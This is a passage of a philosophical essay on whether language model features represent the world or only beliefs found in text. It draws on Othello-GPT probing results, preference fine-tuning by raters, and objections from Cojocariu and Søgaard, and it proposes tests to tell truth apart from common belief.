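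Coelho Mollo and Millière add an argument from efficiency. There are far more ways to describe the world than states of the world to describe. With 200 countries and 50 ways of stating a capital, a network could memorise 10,000 sentences, or it could store 200 capitals and 50 phrasings. Training therefore favours states that track whatever lies behind the different phrasings. This is a good reason to look beyond word patterns, but it doesn't favour facts over beliefs. If writers repeat the mistake about Sydney in all 50 phrasings, a network can store the mistake as efficiently as the truth.

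Coelho Mollo and Millière claim, tentatively and only for limited domains, that pre-training can be enough to give a language model content about the world. Their main example is a network that learned to play a board game.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board. When a player traps a line of the other's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. The lists don't state the colour of any disc, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole board from them. Researchers therefore know exactly what state underlies the tokens, which they don't for most text.

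Li and colleagues used the obvious labels for each square in their probes: "black", "white" and "empty". Linear probes did poorly at reading the colours from the activations, while more complicated probes did well. Nanda and colleagues then found directions that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. The table follows one disc that stays black for four turns.

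| Player about to move | Colour of the disc | From that player's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| White | Black | Yours |
| Black | Black | Mine |
| White | Black | Yours |

A researcher who looked only at positions with Black about to move would find that the label "black" fits the "mine" direction perfectly. They would discover the mistake by also checking positions with White about to move, where the label is wrong for every disc.

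A little algebra shows why the linear probes struggled. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then

*c* = *m* × *t*,

with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of *m* and *t*, even with a constant added, has the same sign as this product in all four cases. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colour from these two quantities, but a probe that can multiply them recovers it every time. The success of a complicated probe shows that the network has enough information to work out the colour, which is weaker than showing that it has a feature for colour.

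The rules of the game may also explain why a network would use "mine" and "yours". The same conditions make a move legal for either player, so one rule in these terms replaces two rules about black and white. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Nanda and colleagues also changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the directions acquired the function of carrying information about the board.

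The experiment is good evidence against the view that the network represents only which moves tend to go together. It is much weaker evidence that the content lies outside the text, because a list of legal moves completely determines the board. If two people were playing on a real board and a sleeve turned over a disc unnoticed, the feature would follow the written moves, not the disc on the table. If the training games included no such accidents, training can't have favoured "the disc on the table" over "the disc according to the record", just as it couldn't separate two labels for the horse feature without any cows at night.

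### What raters reward

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem* calls this their most straightforward argument. In one common kind of post-training, people compare two answers and choose the better one by criteria that include factual accuracy. A method called direct preference optimisation then increases

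log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer),

compared with the same difference in the original model. If the raters prefer accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help to produce them, because those states carry information about the world. On their view, the states can have this content even if the model sometimes makes things up. *Are language models rational?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about belief. A pre-trained model may have no beliefs, because truth isn't a standard that any of its states has to meet, but fine-tuning for truthfulness can supply that standard.

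*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, applies teleosemantics to the same two stages and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that features represent co-occurrence statistics after pre-training, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. It also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having representations directed at it.

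The formula above shows why beliefs are a serious candidate. It includes the model's probabilities and the raters' choice, but not where the Australian parliament sits. Raters who look up the answer will choose "Canberra", but if they share the common mistake and don't check, they will choose "Sydney", and training will make "Sydney" more likely.

Some mistakes by raters don't separate belief from fact in this way. Suppose each rater is wrong about one capital in ten, but the mistakes are scattered enough that the majority is right about every capital. Training then can't favour majority opinion over the facts, or the facts over majority opinion, because the two always agree. Someone who thinks the model's features represent the world can point out that the facts explain why the raters agree. But when most raters make the same mistake, training rewards agreeing with them.

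For questions on which raters share a false belief, the ICML paper gives the better account of what training selected for, because repeating the raters' mistake lowers the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière might answer that training can select a feature despite some errors, as it did with the horse feature that responded to cows, but those errors raised the loss.

A reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion would avoid the problem. If a computer runs the programs a model writes and rewards those that work, the model gains nothing from a popular misconception about programming. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models that control robots, whose training favours states that help bring about a physical result. They don't think adding photographs is enough, because a network may learn only patterns in the pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot wouldn't help either, unless the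 model were trained on what the robot achieves.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to relying on raters at all. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article responds to a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper.) A frog goes hungry when its own prey detector misfires, but when a rater marks a model's answer as false, the judgement depends on the rater's dealings with the world, and the model receives only a signal about its text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters'. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) stresses a related weakness, that the people who supply the text and the ratings can easily distort the truths that reach the model.

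Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. For them, "outside" soon means a deadly vacuum, and their language changes as their lives do. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on what the settlers write. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper contains the beginnings of a reply. The uranium example suggests that a state can depend on other people for its content and still have that content regardless of who interprets it. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model depends on other people completely, which is a substantial difference from animals.

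The Mars example may even help them. The advice about fresh air is dangerously wrong, and it can only be wrong if it is about going outside. On a teleosemantic theory, this would be the same kind of error as the horse feature's error on the dairy farm. Cojocariu could answer that the settlers supply this meaning when they read the advice, so the example doesn't show whether the model's own states have it.

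Søgaard raises a different objection to giving post-training so much weight. Suppose a pre-trained model already gives the best possible answers, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. If only fine-tuned models can refer to the world, this model could refer to Australia after fine-tuning but not before, even though nothing in it had changed.

Philosophers who deny that Swampman has thoughts already accept that history can make such a difference. But Søgaard's case is harder to dismiss as a fantasy, since developers copy models all the time. It also causes trouble for researchers who label features, because they couldn't tell which copy they had by examining the weights alone.

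### Separating truth from common belief

A researcher who finds a feature that is active on true statements should check whether it follows truth or popular opinion. In another invented example, the test set contains 1,000 statements.

| | Most people believe it | Most people disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 50 | 450 |

A feature that followed popular opinion exactly would be active on the 500 statements in the left-hand column. The label "true" would be right about 900 of the 1,000 statements but wrong about all 100 on which truth and opinion differ. Because an accuracy of 90 per cent might look like a success, those 100 statements need a separate score.

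Now suppose the feature is active on 30 of the 50 unpopular truths and on 15 of the 50 popular falsehoods. The label "true" then correctly predicts whether the feature is active for 65 of these 100 statements, and "commonly believed" does so for the other 35. The feature clearly doesn't just track majority opinion, but it might track expert opinion, which appears in the training text and is usually correct.

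A stricter test needs a truth that nobody believes and nobody has written down, but that follows from the text. For instance, the first guidebook to a mountain might give its height as 2,410 metres instead of 2,140, and every later writer might copy the mistake. If the text also contains the surveyors' raw measurements, which nobody has worked through, a model could in principle calculate the right height. A feature that was active on "2,140 metres" and inactive on "2,410 metres" would then be following the evidence rather than any writer's opinion.

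Even this wouldn't show that "true" predicts the feature's activity best. If someone had forged the measurements, the feature would presumably track the forged measurements rather than the facts, so "well supported by the text" would predict its activity better, as "horse-like outline" did for the horse feature.

The feature may also represent something that has no everyday name. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models could have partly "alien" contents, because their training differs so much from human learning. One example might be "what a well-informed rater would accept", which differs from both truth and common belief.

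How the model uses the feature can narrow the choice. Researchers could ask the model "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What do most people think is the capital of Australia?", with the feature on and again with it switched off. If only the answer to the first question changes, the later layers use the feature as a sign of which city is the capital, or at least of what a good answer to a factual question would be. If only the answer to the second changes, "commonly believed" is the better label.
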